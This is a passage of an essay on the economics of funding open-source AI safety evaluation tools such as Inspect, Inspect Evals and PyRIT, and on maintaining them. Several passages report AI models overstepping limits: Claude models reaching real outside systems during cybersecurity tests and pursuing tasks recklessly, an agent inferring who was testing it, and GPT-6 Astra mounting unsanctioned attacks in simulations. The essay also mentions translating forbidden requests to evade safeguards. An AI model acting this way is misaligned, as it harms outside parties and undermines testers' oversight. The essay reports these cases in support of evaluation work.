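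Much of the money also comes from one source. Coefficient Giving says that it and its main partner, the foundation Good Ventures, provide a concentrated share of the field's charitable funding. It admits that it was slow to see that technical safety work had become more valuable, and was still catching up in 2025. Mistakes by a donor this large leave gaps across the whole field.

### What remains unfunded

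A company has good reason to maintain a tool only while it uses the tool. In 2021 Microsoft released an earlier program, Counterfit, for attacking older kinds of machine learning. When generative AI arrived, Counterfit no longer suited the company's red team, which wrote PyRIT instead. This was sensible for Microsoft, but a bank that still uses Counterfit to test an older fraud-detection model now depends on a program its maker no longer needs. An open licence prevents a repeat of what happened to Smyte's customers, but it does not ensure that anyone will fix the code.

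Developers also have little reason to pay for tests likely to embarrass them. Some publish unflattering results about their own models, but they choose what to test and can drop a test later. Handing Petri to a non-profit helps address developers' control of the software, but someone still has to fund the non-profit. Companies such as Gray Swan can provide some of the missing testing, but a security company that sells services to the developers it ranks has to balance candour against sales.

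François and colleagues found few safety benchmarks for languages other than English, or for models that handle images and sound as well as text. They also found that communities affected by AI's harms had too few ways to take part in safety work. An American developer may earn very little from speakers of Yoruba or Quechua, so it has little financial reason to test whether its safeguards work in those languages. This may put those speakers at greater risk, and everyone else too, because an attacker can translate a forbidden request into a language the safeguards handle badly.

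Small users benefit from free code but still have costs. Kyodo, a messaging service with a small team, spends $260 a month running Coop. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) puts this at 60% less than the alternatives. In its first two weeks, the software caught 19 threats to children that Kyodo would otherwise have missed. Kyodo also relied on volunteers from ROOST's community to solve installation problems. A company releasing its internal software has little reason to provide much such help.

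Some free tools are not open. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI offers a free classifier for detecting images of child sexual abuse, but only to organisations it approves. Applicants must be able to review and report such material. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the classifier a club good, even though it is free, and OpenAI can change the terms.

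### What free software is worth

Supporters of public funding often cite a Harvard estimate of the value of open-source software in general. In *The Value of Open Source Software*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) used data on which free packages companies build into their products and websites. They estimated from the length of each program and programmers' wages that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own version of each package it used, they estimated the cost would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much.

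The second figure is a very generous estimate of replacement cost, because companies that lost free software would share the cost of rewriting it, buy substitutes or do without. The framework in the earlier example costs £2.0 million a year and has 40 users. If each user had to build its own, the total would be £80 million, but the framework is worth only £6.0 million to them, because none of them values it at close to £2.0 million. The estimate also covers software that has already succeeded, whereas a funder of new tools has to allow for the many that nobody adopts.

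The study is still good evidence that free code can be worth far more than it costs to write, but it does not show that governments should pay for more of it. Sceptics can reasonably point out that companies, charities and volunteers produced much of this software without a government funding programme.

### How much a grant adds

The disagreement is about additionality, the share of a funded output that would not have existed without the funding. Suppose a government gives £1 million for a safety tool, but a company or charity would have paid for 60% of the work anyway. Only 40% is additional, so the grant buys £400,000 of new work. For the benefits to match the grant, each pound of new work has to yield £2.50. In general, if the additional share is a, the break-even benefit per pound of new work is £1/a. At 80% additionality it is £1.25, and at 10% it is £10.

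This calculation leaves out the value of the £600,000 of private money that the grant displaced, which can still be spent on something else. If each displaced pound yields v pounds of public benefit in its new use, and each pound of additional work yields b pounds, the grant breaks even when 0.4b + 0.6v = 1. Adding the assumed 30% cost of taxation raises the right-hand side to 1.3.

| Benefit from each displaced pound (v) | Break-even benefit per pound of new work (b) | With the 30% cost of taxation |
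|---|---|---|
| £0 | £2.50 | £3.25 |
| £0.50 | £1.75 | £2.50 |
| £1.00 | £1.00 | £1.75 |

It therefore matters whose money the grant replaces. A charity set up to make AI safer will probably spend the savings on its next-best safety project. A company's red team might do the same, or the company's managers might move the money to marketing. If they use it to make models more capable without making them safer, v could be negative.

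A funder should ask when a tool would have appeared without public money and on what terms, as well as whether it would have appeared at all. If Microsoft would have released the same tool two years later, public funding still gives people the tool two years sooner. If a developer would have written the tool but kept it private, the funding gives everyone else access.

No published study appears to measure crowding out for AI safety tools, so the 60% in this example could be far too high or too low. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, found that government grants to American charities reduced private donations by about 75% of the grants' value, mostly because the charities did less fundraising. If that held for safety tools, the break-even figure would be £4, not counting the value of whatever donors did with their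 money instead. A government could reduce the effect by requiring recipients to keep raising money from other sources.

Public money might also attract private money. Coefficient Giving reports that many of the groups it supports want less than half of their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures give them about another dollar. A government grant might have the same effect. But Coefficient Giving wrote this while appealing for donors, and the matching dollar may come out of another safety project's budget.

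### Paying for tools without building them

Some people doubt that governments can do this work well even where a gap exists. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, responds to a 2024 proposal that the US government build its own AI industry, from chips to applications. Lockwood argues that governments cannot solve their staffing problem with higher pay alone, because skilled people also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. Much of the industry's software is already open, and neutral foundations run important parts of it, such as the machine-learning library PyTorch. Governments are free to contribute to those projects.

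The staffing argument applies strongly to red teaming because few people have the necessary skills. If a government institute hires a specialist away from a developer, the total amount of testing may hardly change, even if private funding stays the same. In the short run, a larger public budget could mostly raise specialists' pay.

Yet Lockwood was criticising a far larger project than a testing framework, and his examples of success involve public money. He praises the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation for supplying supercomputers through contractors and partnerships with industry. He objects mainly to governments doing the work themselves, so they could still pay others to do it. They could pay garak's existing contributors to add tests in neglected languages, or buy a closed tool and make it open source, as ROOST did with Cove. Mozilla's *ROOST* says that a small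 Mozilla grant helped start the Columbia University research that became ROOST, so the first payment need not be large.

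## Tools built inside government institutes

The British government hired its own staff to write the software, which Lockwood thinks governments do badly. The science ministry employed one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute had a technical team of more than 30. The government had planned to build software from the start, writing in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the new body would provide technical tools for governance and regulation.

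One recruit was J.J. Allaire, a programmer who had worked on RStudio and Quarto, two open-source programs popular with scientists. Allaire led the development of Inspect, which AISI released in May 2024 under the permissive MIT licence. Allaire explained in *Case study* (2024) that open code helps build trust because outsiders can check the methods behind the institute's results. Allaire also expected openness to give AISI influence over others' testing standards, much the same reason companies give tools away.

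### One small test, part by part

Inspect divides an evaluation into parts that a tester can replace one at a time. A short example in the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial checks whether a model gives sound advice on computer security.

The test starts with a dataset, a table that pairs each question with a reference answer. One question is how to secure cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. Its reference answer lists the settings Secure, SameSite and HttpOnly.

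The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. Here it tells the model to act as a security expert and reply in a few words, then sends the question. If the model replies that the site should mark its cookies HttpOnly and Secure and set SameSite to "Strict", a program that compared the reply letter by letter with the reference answer would mark it wrong, even though the advice is good. The scorer therefore uses a language model to check whether the reply contains the right facts. The tutorial also has a scorer for mathematics that uses a model to check whether two expressions are equivalent, so 3 + 2x gets full marks when the reference answer is 2x + 3.

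A scorer can report a standard error with the score to show how much of the result might be luck. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so another model that scores 76% may be just as good. Asking 400 questions would halve the error to 2 points but quadruple the number of paid calls to the model. AISI has released a separate open tool for this problem, optstop. According to AISI's *Blog*, it continues testing where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

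The log keeps the questions, replies and grades, which a viewer displays in a web browser. If the grader wrongly rejected the cookie answer, someone reading the log could see the mistake. Inspect can also turn a folder of logs into a table with one row per question, which makes it easy to find the questions that every model gets wrong. Some of these questions will be hard, and some will have a faulty reference answer.

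This test needs no sandbox because the model only writes text. If the tester replaces the solver with an agent that runs commands, one more line of code puts those commands in an isolated container. Another small change replaces Inspect's simple built-in agent with a commercial one, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

The main economic benefit of this design is cheaper test development. A virologist with 50 good questions only has to supply the dataset and some notes for the grader, because the rest of the program already exists. This helps small specialist teams most, since they are the least likely to have a programmer to spare.

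### The Engineering Playbook

AISI needs a good deal more than a framework to test the most advanced models. Its own sets of tests took thousands of hours to write, as the UK AI Security Institute reported after its first year. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the whole set-up, which it divides into five layers:

- **Evaluate** is the framework that runs the tests and makes results comparable across developers' models.
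- **Isolate** covers the sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- **Connect** is the software between the researchers and the companies whose models they call. It lets the institute audit calls and control their cost.
- **Run** is the researcher's working platform, including the machine, the data and the computing power.
- **Scale** is the use of supercomputers to host the largest models that anyone can download.

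A team can adopt one layer without the others. The playbook links to open code only where such code exists, so readers must build some parts themselves from a description. A university group could probably start using the first two layers on an ordinary computer within days. The last layer is of little use without a supercomputer, even if AISI documents it well.

### Why containment matters

AISI began writing its own sandbox software because existing products were too limited. Some could run a model's Python code safely but gave it no access to files or the internet, which a realistic hacking test may need. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, describes a design in which Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the model's commands. The toolkit supports ordinary containers, clusters of containers for more complicated practice networks, and virtual machines, which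 imitate a whole computer and give stronger isolation for the most dangerous tests.

AISI's accompanying guidance treats isolation as three separate decisions: which tools the model may use, how firmly to keep it off the computer that hosts the sandbox, and which outside systems it may reach over a network. Testers can make a test very secure in one of these respects but leave it insecure in another.

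Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also faulted the models. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

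The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own incident in July differed because staff had left internet access open on purpose. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. A few weeks before the incident, AISI had published a playbook that recommends matching containment to risk. It already had detailed limits on network access for its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

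A badly contained test can harm people who neither took part in it nor benefit from it. Economists call this an external cost, and it complicates the case for giving tools away. Free software lets more teams run dangerous tests, including teams with no security staff to notice an unusual data transfer. Safer default settings can reduce the risk for all of these teams. In October 2026, for example, Inspect's maintainers changed its standard sandbox so that an agent can no longer write to folders on the host computer unless the tester deliberately permits it.

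Containment also has to stop information from getting in. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, staff put an open-source agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform and took some precautions to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator, and a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knows who is testing it may behave differently from one that doesn't, so a leak like this can make test results unreliable.

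### Who uses Inspect

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, provides the best evidence that Inspect is useful outside the UK AI Security Institute. After a three-month trial, Apollo retired its own framework, and it now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. It told the institute that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", in particular secure sandboxes for agents. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, uses Inspect as the base for its own open-source system for running large evaluations and contributes code back to Inspect.

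Apollo gave up a working tool of its own for Inspect, which is stronger evidence of Inspect's usefulness than a download. If "months" means six months of one engineer's time, at the £120,000 a year assumed in the earlier example, Apollo made a one-off saving of roughly £60,000, plus whatever it would have spent on keeping its own features up to date. That could easily be less than the £150,000 a year per user assumed in that example. A group with no framework would save more.

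More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main code by June 2026, compared with the 71 that AppSec Santa counts for garak. Someone who fixed a spelling mistake counts the same as someone who wrote a major feature, so the number is better evidence of interest than of work done. The companion collection, Inspect Evals, grew from dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 to more than 200, though each is useful only while somebody keeps it working. Allaire has also named Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Inspect's users, according to the talk notes in hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*.

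Almost all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in Inspect. AISI chose which users to quote, and its announcement would not include a group that tried the software and gave up. AISI also helped Apollo, METR and the American testing centre adopt the sandbox plugins, so the best-known users had more support than a group without ties to AISI would get. Even so, there is little reason to doubt that Inspect is popular, because METR and Apollo both have the skills to build something else if they prefer.

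A tool's popularity, however, is a poor measure of how much it improves safety, because safety improves only when a test finds a problem and somebody acts on it. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Praise from Inspect's users does not show whether OpenAI changed anything in response to that finding.

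### What it takes to keep a framework working

AISI's *Changelog* for Inspect lists 11 releases in October 2026. Many of the changes keep Inspect compatible with other companies' products, for example by adding support for new models from Google, OpenAI and Moonshot, or by fixing problems that arose when another company altered its software.

Other changes fixed faults that could have affected users' results. Until 6 October, two of Inspect's scorers could award a perfect score when the reference answer was effectively blank. Later that month the maintainers fixed a fault that had let an agent's commands go unrecorded in the transcript. They also fixed one that could shift the letters in a multiple-choice test, so that the right answer no longer matched its label. Mistakes like these can affect everyone who uses a shared framework, but all users can also get the fixes, whereas a private framework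 might have kept the same mistakes for years.

The pace of releases creates extra work for users. Four of the October releases contained breaking changes, which can stop an existing test from working until somebody edits it. This is a minor nuisance for METR, but a professor who runs one evaluation a year may find each time that it no longer works.

AISI started Inspect but no longer develops it alone. *Inspect* names two developers, AISI and Meridian Labs, a non-profit that Allaire founded and that took over Petri from Anthropic. Sharing the work protects Inspect against cuts at AISI, but it also means that two of the most important open safety tools, Inspect and Petri, depend on the same non-profit.

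### Dioptra and Project Moonshot

The American and Singaporean governments have also built open testing tools, for different users. NIST, the US measurement agency, wrote Dioptra to measure how much a particular attack damages a machine-learning model. A researcher might corrupt some of a model's training data, or make tiny changes to the pictures it classifies, and see how far its accuracy falls. These tests have more to do with a model's reliability under attack than with whether the model itself is dangerous. Dioptra records each experiment so that other people can repeat it.

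Singapore's Project Moonshot is for companies that build products on language models. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched it in 2024 through the AI Verify Foundation. The agency had set up this non-profit the year before, with Google, IBM, Microsoft and others as members. Moonshot combines ready-made benchmarks with red-teaming tools, and people can use it through a web page without writing code. A bank checking its customer-service chatbot would probably find Moonshot easier to use than Inspect, but a researcher testing whether an agent can break into a network would want Inspect.

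The American testing centre is part of NIST, which built Dioptra, but it adopted Inspect's sandbox plugins for its agent tests. This suggests that a government that needs a framework for testing agents can use an existing one instead of writing its own. The choice is no criticism of Dioptra, which NIST designed for a different purpose.

AISI is also well placed to maintain Inspect because it uses the tool for nearly all of its automated evaluations. When Inspect breaks, AISI's staff can't run those evaluations. An agency that makes a tool mainly for other people learns about faults later and has less reason to fix them quickly. The drawback, as with Microsoft's tools, is that AISI will have much less reason to maintain Inspect if it stops needing it.

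### When to build and when to pay others

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four ways to get an evaluation written:

| Who writes it | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Security, independence, access to classified information | Uses a lot of resources; does little to build up outside evaluators |
| An institute with contractors | Specialist knowledge, access to classified information, easier oversight | Uses a lot of resources; coordination costs |
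| Outside groups with grants | More evaluators, freedom to experiment, independent repeats of results | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
| An AI developer | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest; weaker oversight |

Under one proposal, the government would choose who writes a test in two steps. It would first identify who has the expertise, money, security clearance and model access to write it, then consider which of them would be quickest and which are independent enough. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the government has to consider whether it could detect a test that didn't work. A developer's test may be acceptable if outsiders can easily check it, but is much less so if they have to take it on trust.

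Who should write a safety test can depend on what it measures, even within biology. Thurnherr and colleagues would have government institutes write tests of whether a model could give detailed instructions for making an advanced biological weapon, because testers may need classified information and unusually deep access to the model. Testing how much a model helps a beginner by explaining information that is already public requires biologists and volunteers, but probably no classified information. For these tests, Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to write tests that others can verify. They recommend much the same for hacking tests that use a model only through its normal interface.

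AISI's decision to build Inspect itself looks like a good one, even though by these criteria, which are sound for tests, it should have paid somebody else to write the framework. A framework contains no secrets and needs no special access to any model, and anyone can check open code. But AISI needed the software urgently for its own work, and programmers who sat near the testers could learn quickly what the testers wanted. Thurnherr and colleagues themselves recommend that public bodies publish tools like Inspect. The criteria do help to explain the later arrangement with Meridian, since the work became easier to share once the hard design decisions had been made.

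Thurnherr and co-authors also worry that a government institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget shrinks, and would like private evaluators to do most evaluations eventually. To make these evaluators less dependent on developers' fees, they suggest that an institute negotiate access to models for outside groups. This could be excellent value, since AISI already has access that outside groups can't get with money alone. The paper's enthusiasm for funding outside groups calls for some caution, because its co-authors include staff of Apollo and SecureBio, which both do the kind of work that such funding would pay for.

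Dean Ball, a policy writer sceptical of heavy AI regulation, argued early in the second Trump administration for preserving the US AI Safety Institute and increasing its budget. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, Ball wrote that assessing whether AI could help someone cause a catastrophe is plainly a job for the state. The institute had no power to regulate anyone, and it already had the staff and the agreements with developers, so Ball thought rebuilding the same ability elsewhere would waste effort.

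Ball would also have the institute write and release the basic tools for testing agents. Ball gives the example of a hospital's technology chief who wants to buy an AI system to update health records. The regulator tells the hospital little more than to do a good job and write a report about it. Neither can define a good job, because nobody has measured how reliably such systems do the work. The institute would supply common tools, publish guidelines and perhaps pay for some of the tests, but Ball does not expect it to write tests for every industry. A reader of the essay replied that even this is too broad, and that existing regulators should commission the tests for their own industries while the institute sticks to national security.

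Regulators would need much the same underlying software to run their tests, so it would be wasteful for each to buy it separately. A central institute can supply this framework and leave the tests themselves to the regulators, who know their sectors better. A health regulator, for example, knows far more about hospitals than a team of hacking experts does.

Ball's argument supports having capable people in government, but they could in principle use software written elsewhere. Still, a government that contracts everything out may lose the ability to tell a good test from a bad one, because that takes staff who can read the code and the logs. Such staff will write some tools anyway, and publishing those tools then costs relatively little. A sensible division of labour would have the state write the tests that need secret information, build shared software only when it needs the software for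 its own work and nobody has released anything suitable, and pay outsiders for most of the rest.

Government teams can also disappear quickly. Ball writes that on the first day of the new administration, the US personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing recently hired staff, who have less job protection. Nearly everyone at the American institute was a recent hire. The administration later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived. If it had closed, any software that only it maintained would have lost its maintainers within weeks.

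### AISI's money

AISI's budget is about $80 million a year, if ABC News is right that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of it. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists testing, research and the development of technical standards as uses for the money. It doesn't specify how many years the £120 million covers, so the yearly increase can't be calculated from it. It also specifies no share for open tools.

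The tools would need only a small part of the £120 million, which would fund the hypothetical £2.0 million-a-year framework from the earlier example for 60 years. But inside AISI, software for outsiders has to compete for money with the testing of each new model, which is more urgent and gets far more attention from ministers. Without a set share of the budget, the maintainers have to win their funding again whenever money is short.

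## Paying to maintain tools after release

AISI's staff maintain Inspect because they depend on it every day. Inspect Evals, the companion collection of ready-made tests, has had less secure support. It is free to copy, but maintaining it takes up maintainers' scarce time. AISI began paying outside contractors to manage it in January 2025, and that September the contractors had to ask charitable donors for part of the cost.

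### How a released tool decays

A test can stop working even though nobody has touched it, because most programs rely on packages that other people keep changing. In April 2026, a minor update to MLX, a machine-learning library for Apple computers, broke three programs that run language models. One wouldn't compile, and another returned no text. According to *SiliconBench* (2026), a benchmark of such programs, two of the three were working again in the same round of updates, but the third stayed broken.

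Some faults are harder to notice than an outright failure. *SiliconBench* also describes a model that one program had imported without the markers that separate speakers' turns. The scoring program could not read about 92% of the model's answers on one task, so anyone who looked only at the score would have blamed the model.

New models can also cause testing software to fail, and they are the ones testers most want to test. Until AISI fixed the fault in late October 2026, Inspect could fail with Claude models it did not recognise if an agent's tools changed.

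Other faults are in the tests from the start. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands. The auditors drew on users' complaints and public records of runs, and used AI agents to pick out suspect tasks for people to judge. They found problems in about a third of the benchmark. In some tasks, the automatic check did not match the instructions.

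Finding faults in a test's code is expensive. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how contributors to Inspect Evals check their version of a published test. They run a leading model on it and investigate if the score differs from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common because researchers often leave out settings that others need to repeat their results. To save money, contributors often check only 10–20% of the questions or stop after spending $100. If 5 questions out of 500 had a fault that crashes the program, a random 10% sample would have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. Somebody also has to repeat the manual checks whenever the test's code changes.

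A popular tool takes more work to maintain, since every new user may report faults or send in code. Volunteers don't necessarily stay to help. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that developers gather around an open model when it comes out and soon move on to newer ones.

AI has made code quick to write, but people still have to review it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) reports that several projects have adopted rules on AI-generated contributions. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, now lets maintainers refuse all code from strangers. AI can also reduce maintainers' work. *SiliconBench* has an AI agent that updates packages and proposes fixes, but it cannot alter the tasks or the scoring, and people review its changes.

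### Inspect Evals and its three-month contract

By September 2025, Inspect Evals had more than 90 evaluations. Its users included staff at AISI, METR and the American testing centre, which had based its own version of the Cybench hacking challenges on the one in Inspect Evals. The maintainers worked for Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit that expected about £53,000 from AISI for September to November.

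Arcadia asked AISI to fund 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5, but got funding for 1.2. AISI's budget was tight, and the contract total now had to include value-added tax, which would go back to the government. This left Arcadia with under 45 hours of engineering time a week, when it needed at least 68 to meet its response targets four times out of five. The targets were a first reply within three days to anyone who submitted code or reported a fault, and follow-ups on submitted code within 24 hours. If all 68 hours were work that had to be done eventually, the backlog would grow by 23 hours a week. After three months it would reach about 300 hours, more than six weeks' work for the whole team.

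The lack of upkeep was already causing problems for users. Six AISI employees and two from the American centre had sent Arcadia detailed feedback. Some users didn't trust the tests' code and checked it themselves, so several organisations repeated the same checks. Tests could also fail silently, for instance because someone had set up a tool wrongly.

Arcadia asked donors for $50,000 and raised the full amount, enough to bring it to about three full-time staff until the end of November. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a charitable budget and wrote that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over.

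The $50,000 was about 0.06% of AISI's current annual budget. AISI may have had better uses for the money, and most of the evidence that it was needed comes from the people who asked for it. But several AISI staff wrote in support, and one called the collection "core to the work I do". The hours testers lose to faulty tests are easy to overlook in a budget because the institute is already paying their salaries.

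The donation did not solve the underlying problem. Inspect Evals' maintainers announced in *About the Register* that they would stop accepting code for new tests from 8 May 2026. The collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and they found that maintaining quality and compatibility in one package was "not sustainable". Fixing every dependency at a known version keeps results stable, but two tests may need different versions of the same dependency. Authors now keep new tests in their own repositories and submit a short file that adds them to a public register. Each of these tests installs separately, so an update to one can't break another.

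The register saves the maintainers time by leaving much of the upkeep to each test's author. An academic who has published the paper has little reason to spend years answering bug reports, so new tests may now decay one by one with few people noticing. Most quality checks no longer block a submission, though they can still warn users. Even a test that runs properly may mislead. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an outside audit of 124 evaluations in the collection, distinguishes between running a test's code and reproducing the conclusion someone drew from it.

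By November 2026, Generality Labs, a London non-profit, was maintaining the Inspect Evals collection. Under the policy in *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (Inspect Evals, 2026), only people approved in advance may submit code. Others can report faults and upload the logs. This protects the maintainers' time but turns away some volunteer work. One test, SciKnowEval, doesn't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14 because it needs a package that installs only on older versions.

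### What happened after Heartbleed

The best-known case of neglected upkeep is OpenSSL, free software that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL's public code for two years. It affected a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The internet research firm Netcraft estimated that half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

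When the Heartbleed vulnerability was disclosed in April 2014, OpenSSL had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The fund then paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

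The fund's successor is the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which companies also pay for. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 117 member organisations, security funding for more than 60 projects, and 52 fixed vulnerabilities. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million for open-source security from a group that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

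This history supports sceptics of public funding, since companies paid for much of the repair without a government programme. But the companies acted only after a disaster, and their own businesses depended on the code. A faulty safety test is unlikely to fail so visibly. It may give a dangerous model a reassuring score, which the model's developer has little reason to question.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

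Germany uses public money to maintain open-source tools. Its Sovereign Tech Agency is a subsidiary of the federal innovation agency, and parliament first allocated funds for the work in May 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Sovereign Tech Agency*. GitHub reports that the agency invested more than €23 million in 60 open-source projects from 2022 to 2024, an average of about €380,000 each.

Projects apply to the agency, which considers how widely people use the software, how much other software depends on it, and how vulnerable it is. If the agency accepts a project, they agree on tasks with milestones, and the agency pays for the work under a service contract. The desktop system GNOME, for example, received €1 million in 2023 for work that included encrypting users' home folders and improving accessibility.

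A fund for AI safety tools would need different criteria, because a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may have only ten users, but a government may rely on all of them. The German agency's choices are hard to reduce to a rule. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) examines the projects that the agency and an OpenSSF fund chose, and concludes that neither security nor the survival of projects fully explains the decisions.

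Milestones suit improvements better than routine upkeep, since nobody can list next year's faults in advance. The Sovereign Tech Agency also has a fellowship programme for individuals. According to its *Investing in the infrastructure of the 21st century*, the 2026 round is open to technical writers and community managers as well as maintainers. This is a sensible use of money, because clear instructions leave maintainers with fewer questions to answer.

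Supporters want the European Union to do the same on a larger scale. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* calls for at least €350 million from the EU's next long-term budget, with companies and national governments also contributing to the fund. Spread over the seven years mentioned in Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025), that would be €50 million a year, about four times the German agency's early annual spending. Supporters were still making this case to the European Commission in May 2026, in OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026).

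### Whether money improves the software

Spending totals and counts of funded projects don't show whether the software improved. The Atlantic Council's *O$$ Security* (2024) examined whether funding is associated with better security practices. It covered the 1,000 most popular packages in each of PyPI and npm, large collections of open-source code for Python and JavaScript, respectively. An automated tool looked for six kinds of funding, including GitHub sponsorships, donations through Open Collective, and payments from Tidelift, a company that collects money from businesses for maintainers. Another tool, Scorecard, rated each project's security practices from 0 to 10, using checks such as whether the project tests its code automatically and fixes known vulnerabilities.

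Python projects funded by Tidelift, Open Collective or sponsors of the whole project scored at least about one point higher than unfunded projects. Among JavaScript packages, only Open Collective and whole-project sponsorship were associated with higher overall scores. Sponsorship of individual programmers seemed to make little difference. Projects with several funders tended to do better still. However, funded JavaScript projects were less likely to use tools that keep their dependencies up to date.

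The study can't show that the money caused the better scores, because well-run projects may be better at attracting money. Let Y₁ be a project's score with funding and Y₀ its score without. The gap between funded and unfunded projects then has two parts:

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | funded] + (E[Y₀ | funded] − E[Y₀ | unfunded])

The first term is the effect of the money, and the bracketed term is the lead that funded projects would have had without it. If funded projects average 6, unfunded ones average 5, and the funded ones would have averaged 5.7 without the money, then the money added only 0.3 points.

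The measures also have limits. The funding tool recorded whether a project had a source of money, not how much it received, so the study provides little evidence about what a larger budget would buy. Tidelift requires projects to have a written security policy, which Scorecard also rewards, so part of the link between Tidelift and Scorecard ratings is automatic. A safety test could also earn a high Scorecard rating while marking correct answers as wrong.

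Tidelift's figures are somewhat better evidence that payment causes improvement, because they follow projects over time. It paid 26 projects to improve particular Scorecard results, and their scores rose steadily over 20 months while those of other projects stayed level or fell. But the sample is small and the company was assessing its own programme. When Tidelift asked the maintainers whether they would continue this work without the payments, 55% were neutral or unlikely to. This suggests that some of the improvement may last only while the payments continue.

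Newer results mostly come from funders as well. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund pays maintainers to take part in a three-week security programme. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports security improvements at 67 projects that received $10,000 each. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these improvements the maintainers would have made anyway. Linux Foundation Europe's *Facilitating Open Source Maintenance* still treats how to define success in open-source funding as an open question.

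A fund with more good applicants than money could settle much of this by choosing among them by lottery. The Atlantic Council considered a randomised trial impractical for its own project because it would have had to raise the money and persuade projects to accept it. A public fund already has the money and the applicants. It could follow the funded and unfunded projects for two years, and for test collections it could plant known faults and count how many the maintainers find.

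### Grants, service contracts and retainers

A one-off grant suits a job with a clear end, such as replacing an abandoned package. But it also rewards work that a funder can point to, such as a new feature. When the grant ends, the project has more code to maintain and nobody paid to maintain it.

Short grants are also hard on the people who receive them. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, Duong describes getting Inspect work funded $10,000 at a time. Duong planned to work for two months but worked for seven, five of them unpaid, and made 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related tools. Meridian Labs based two packages on this work. The $20,000 in funding averaged less than $3,000 a month, compared with the $15,000 a month Duong estimated for an industry salary. Funders can't count on programmers to work unpaid while looking for the next grant.

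Under a service contract, maintainers are paid for what the contract specifies. The buyer can require a reply within three days and replace a contractor who doesn't deliver, which is an advantage over a grant. But a contractor can reply quickly without fixing the fault, and payment per fixed fault encourages maintainers to choose the easy ones. Maintainers also tend to put the paying customer's requests first, so a contract that serves AISI well may do little for a university group.

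Contracts for new work can be far larger than those for upkeep. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* lists a £5 million AISI contract with the research group Rethink Priorities. That contract covers different work from Arcadia's £53,000 contract, and probably a longer period. Still, an institute that commissions new tests at this scale should set aside some money to keep them working.

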